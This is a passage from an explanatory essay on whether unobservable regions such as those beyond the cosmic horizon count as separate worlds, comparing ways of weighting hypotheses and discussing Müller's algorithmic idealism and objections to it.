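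Whether the photon makes a difference also depends on whose observations we include. If creatures beyond our horizon see it arrive, C and V are not observationally equivalent in the strict sense, which covers every observer in a world. If we include only our own observations, which worlds count as equivalent varies from place to place. For example, if a spaceship crossed our horizon, people on Earth could adopt the convention that the ship had vanished and the crew could adopt the convention that Earth had, but each group would know that the other was wrong.

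### Counting by structure

A second position counts each isomorphism class once:

1. A world is nothing more than its structure.
2. Two histories have the same structure exactly when they are isomorphic.
3. Therefore, isomorphic histories are one world, and all other histories are different worlds.

C and V are then two worlds, because the photon's path ends in one and continues in the other. Someone who believes that spacetime points have their own identities will deny that a world is only its structure, as in the debate about the hole argument.

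As with the ring, the claim about isomorphism also leaves open what structure a translation has to preserve. If a world consists only of spacetime events and their causal order, and we treat the photon's effect on spacetime as negligible, removing the photon changes nothing, so C and V are the same world. They are different worlds if the structure also includes matter. We could include whatever appears in the laws, but different things appear in the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian versions of mechanics. Observation cannot settle which structure to use, because we could never detect the difference between C and V.

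### Counting every description

The third position treats every description as a separate hypothesis:

1. A reasoner works only with descriptions, so it needs no criterion for when two of them give the same world.
2. Each description should have a weight that depends on its own length.
3. Therefore, every program for C and every program for V is a separate hypothesis.

A computer can easily apply this rule, since it only has to compare texts. But under this rule, rewording a theory changes its probability, which seemed absurd for the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian versions of mechanics. *A note on the description complexity of physical theories* (2010) points out that a programmer who repeatedly rewrites a Lagrangian program without changing what it does may end up with one that looks distinctly Hamiltonian.

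The reasoner probably also needs a criterion. To find the probability that the photon continues, it has to add up the weights of all the programs in which this happens, so it must work out which programs those are. It cannot do that just by comparing their texts.

*The Strong Occam's Razor* asks whether several puzzles about equivalent theories are really the same question. One is whether "physics as we know it" is more probable than "Odin created physics as we know it". Another is whether one definition of the real numbers is truer than another. The three positions give different counts, if we assume that the structure of a world includes everything that happens in it but no identities for points:

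| Pair of descriptions | By observations | By structure | By text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photon continues, or vanishes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Physics alone, or physics that Odin created | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All matter where it is, or three feet farther east | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Real numbers as binary expansions, or as Dedekind cuts | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The puzzles about Odin and the real numbers therefore have the same answer if we count worlds by observations or by text, but different answers if we count them by structure.

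### Dividing weight and adding weight

The number of worlds does not determine their weights. Suppose theory T has one version and its rival R has three. In R's first version, things that cross the horizon continue to exist. In the second they vanish at once, and in the third they vanish a year later. T assigns a probability of 0.9 to a particular result in our next experiment, and all three versions of R assign it 0.3.

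We could give each theory a weight of 1/2 and divide R's half equally among its versions. Or we could let each version add its own weight, equal to that of T:

| Method | T | Each version of R | R in total | Probability of the result | Probability of T after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 3/4 |
| Adding | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.45 | 1/2 |

Dividing R's half of the prior probability into parts changes no prediction. However many parts there are, the probability of the result is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6. Adding instead raises R's share to ¾, which lowers the probability of the result to ¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.3 = 0.45. A single occurrence of the result, though, makes the two hypotheses equally probable again.

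A universal prior adds the weights of the versions, but those weights are unequal. Suppose the rule for vanishing takes 20 bits, plus a code for a delay of n years. The weights of these codes, like those of programs, sum to at most 1, so all the versions in which things vanish add at most about a millionth to the weight of the plain version. If we attach the rule to T, its weight grows by the same fraction, so the odds stay the same, as they did when we added comments to programs.

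Counting such worlds separately can also support a preference for simple theories. In *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor*, Leuenberger (2025) gives equal votes to all models at ever higher levels of complexity and argues that the predictions with the most votes agree with those of the simplest models. One interpretation is that a simple model has many longer variants and each gets a vote, as in Malcolm's count of axiom lists. Someone who merged all the variants before voting would need another reason to prefer simple theories.

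### When the count changes a decision

Yudkowsky ends the essay with a practical case. Suppose a ship carrying colonists to a distant supercluster would cross our horizon decades before it arrived, so the colonists could never send a message back once they settled. If things continue to exist past the horizon, 100 people will live happily in the colony. The money for the voyage could instead save 60 people on Earth.

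The colony survives under T and under the first version of R, so its chances depend on how we weigh R's versions:

| Weights of R's three versions | Weight of T | Probability of the experimental result | Probability that the colony survives | Average number of colonists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 67 |
| 1/20, 9/40, 9/40 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 11/20 | 55 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.45 | 1/2 | 50 |

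An agent that wants as many people as possible to live should launch the ship if it uses the weights in the first row, and spend the money on Earth if it uses those in the second. The two rows lead to the same prediction about the experiment and differ only in how they divide R's half, so that division can change a decision.

An agent that cares only about its own experiences has no reason to distinguish these two rows, because it will never learn what happened to the colony. The weights in the third row could change its decisions, but only because they also change its prediction about the experiment. If we count by observations, the probability that the colony survives is undefined. We could adopt the convention that it survives, but a convention is a poor reason to spend money that could save 60 people. If we use the universal prior with the 20-bit rule, the colony is almost certain to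 survive the crossing, and an agent that cares about the colony should launch the ship.

Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, idle hidden detail such as the photon would make no difference to the agent. The colonists could matter, because their minds may carry out computations that the agent cares about.

Goals about unseen things can also go badly wrong. Yudkowsky imagines demons who will torture 3^^^3 people, somewhere we can never check, if we say the word "Niblick". 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with more than 7 trillion threes. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe the demons, their probability is about 10^-301, but multiplying 3^^^3 by this hardly reduces it. An agent minimizing the expected number of victims would therefore never say the word. Yudkowsky accepts that in theory such cases break the rule of ignoring additional invisibles, but he cannot think of one that does so in practice.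 Counting by observations avoids the problem, but it doesn't address the colonists or the box.

### A theory without an external world

The physicist Markus Müller avoids the question by not assuming an external world. Müller (2020), in *Law without law*, starts from the state of an observer, a finite string of bits that contains everything the observer perceives and remembers, consciously or not. If the present state is x, the next is x0 or x1. The chance that the new bit is a is

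P(a | x) = M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

where M(x) is, as before, the probability that a universal monotone machine's output starts with x. Solomonoff's learner uses the same kind of formula to form beliefs, but Müller treats it as a law of nature. An insect that crawls over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling next, even if it has no beliefs. The numbers depend on the choice of machine, so the theory predicts only what is true for every choice.

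Müller proves that something like an external world then appears. Let μ be a computable probability law for sequences of observations, and K(μ) the length of its shortest program. With probability at least 2^-K(μ), the observer's chances converge to those given by μ. If they do, the observer can explain its experience with a computable process and a function that reads the observer's bits from the state of the process. The process and the function correspond to Hutter's history program and observer program. The lower bound is higher for laws with shorter programs, but Müller does not know whether convergence to some computable law is certain.

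Many processes give the same μ. Müller points out that we can already describe our world in different coordinates, as a simulation on a Turing machine, or with Bohm's particles added, and he considers the choice between these descriptions a matter of usefulness. C and V would be two more models of this kind. Neither is the real world, so we need not decide whether they are one world or two. Programs based on either can contribute to M, but they affect only the chances of future observations.

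The theory also has to explain why observers seem to share a world. Suppose Alice sees Bob, and a computable process in her world produces his string of bits. As the string grows, the probabilities of what Bob will see next converge to those that Alice's world gives him. But if Bob's state is much simpler than the laws of Alice's world together with his location in it, the two sets of probabilities can differ greatly, and Müller calls him a "probabilistic zombie". Alice might then be almost certain to see Bob watch the sunrise, while Bob would probably see something else.

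Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, develops the approach into a broader framework and applies it to Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random fluctuations, with false memories. In some models of the universe they vastly outnumber ordinary brains, which seems to imply that we are probably Boltzmann brains. Müller replies that the number of copies is irrelevant, and that observations that continue an orderly life are more probable than random noise because they are easier to compress.

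### Objections to Müller's theory

In McQueen and Müller (2026), *Realism about the external world*, Müller debates the theory with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes that an external world exists. McQueen asks what the probabilities are probabilities of. If selves exist in addition to the strings and move from one to the next, a relative's self could make an unlikely move and leave us talking to a body without a self. If selves are only sequences of connected states, something has to connect the states. In an ordinary world, continuity in space and time can connect them, but Müller's strings are not in space or time, and every possible continuation of a string has some probability.

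Müller answers that the theory needs no selves and takes the question "what happens to me next?" as basic, without reducing it to anything else. If someone is copied repeatedly, all the copies are equally conscious, and no external fact determines which of them the original became. Müller compares this to the way physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. But quantum probabilities match the frequencies of results in experiments that anyone can repeat. Müller concedes that the theory's probabilities cannot generally be matched to frequencies in this way, so their meaning needs more work.

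McQueen also questions the treatment of Boltzmann brains. An observer's state includes information the observer is unaware of, like the signs of the table's edge in the insect's nervous system. A Boltzmann brain's state might similarly contain signs of its chaotic surroundings, which would make its disintegration easy to predict and therefore probable. Müller replies that the surroundings of nearly all such brains are random and almost independent of the brain's state, so the state doesn't help compress what comes next. However, Müller accepts that the theory still has to explain how observers who know only part of their own state should make predictions.

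The theorems also cover only a simplified model in which observers never lose information. Sienicki (2024), in *Algorithmic Idealism I*, notes that people do forget and that nobody has extended the results to a model that includes forgetting. The theory has not reproduced the full statistics of quantum mechanics. Only the person concerned could check its most distinctive predictions, such as whether a patient will wake up in a computer simulation. The 2026 version of *Algorithmic Idealism* argues that success with ordinary predictions would support these private ones. Sienicki considers it a central difficulty that other people cannot test the private ones.

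The theory does little to help someone decide whether to launch the colony ship. Its list already includes every possible observer state, whether or not the ship leaves, so it is unclear what the launch would add. Sienicki points out that a law about future states does not assign anyone welfare or moral status, and that it does not show that shutting down a simulation is harmless. The theory would need further premises about welfare and about how one person's actions affect other observers.
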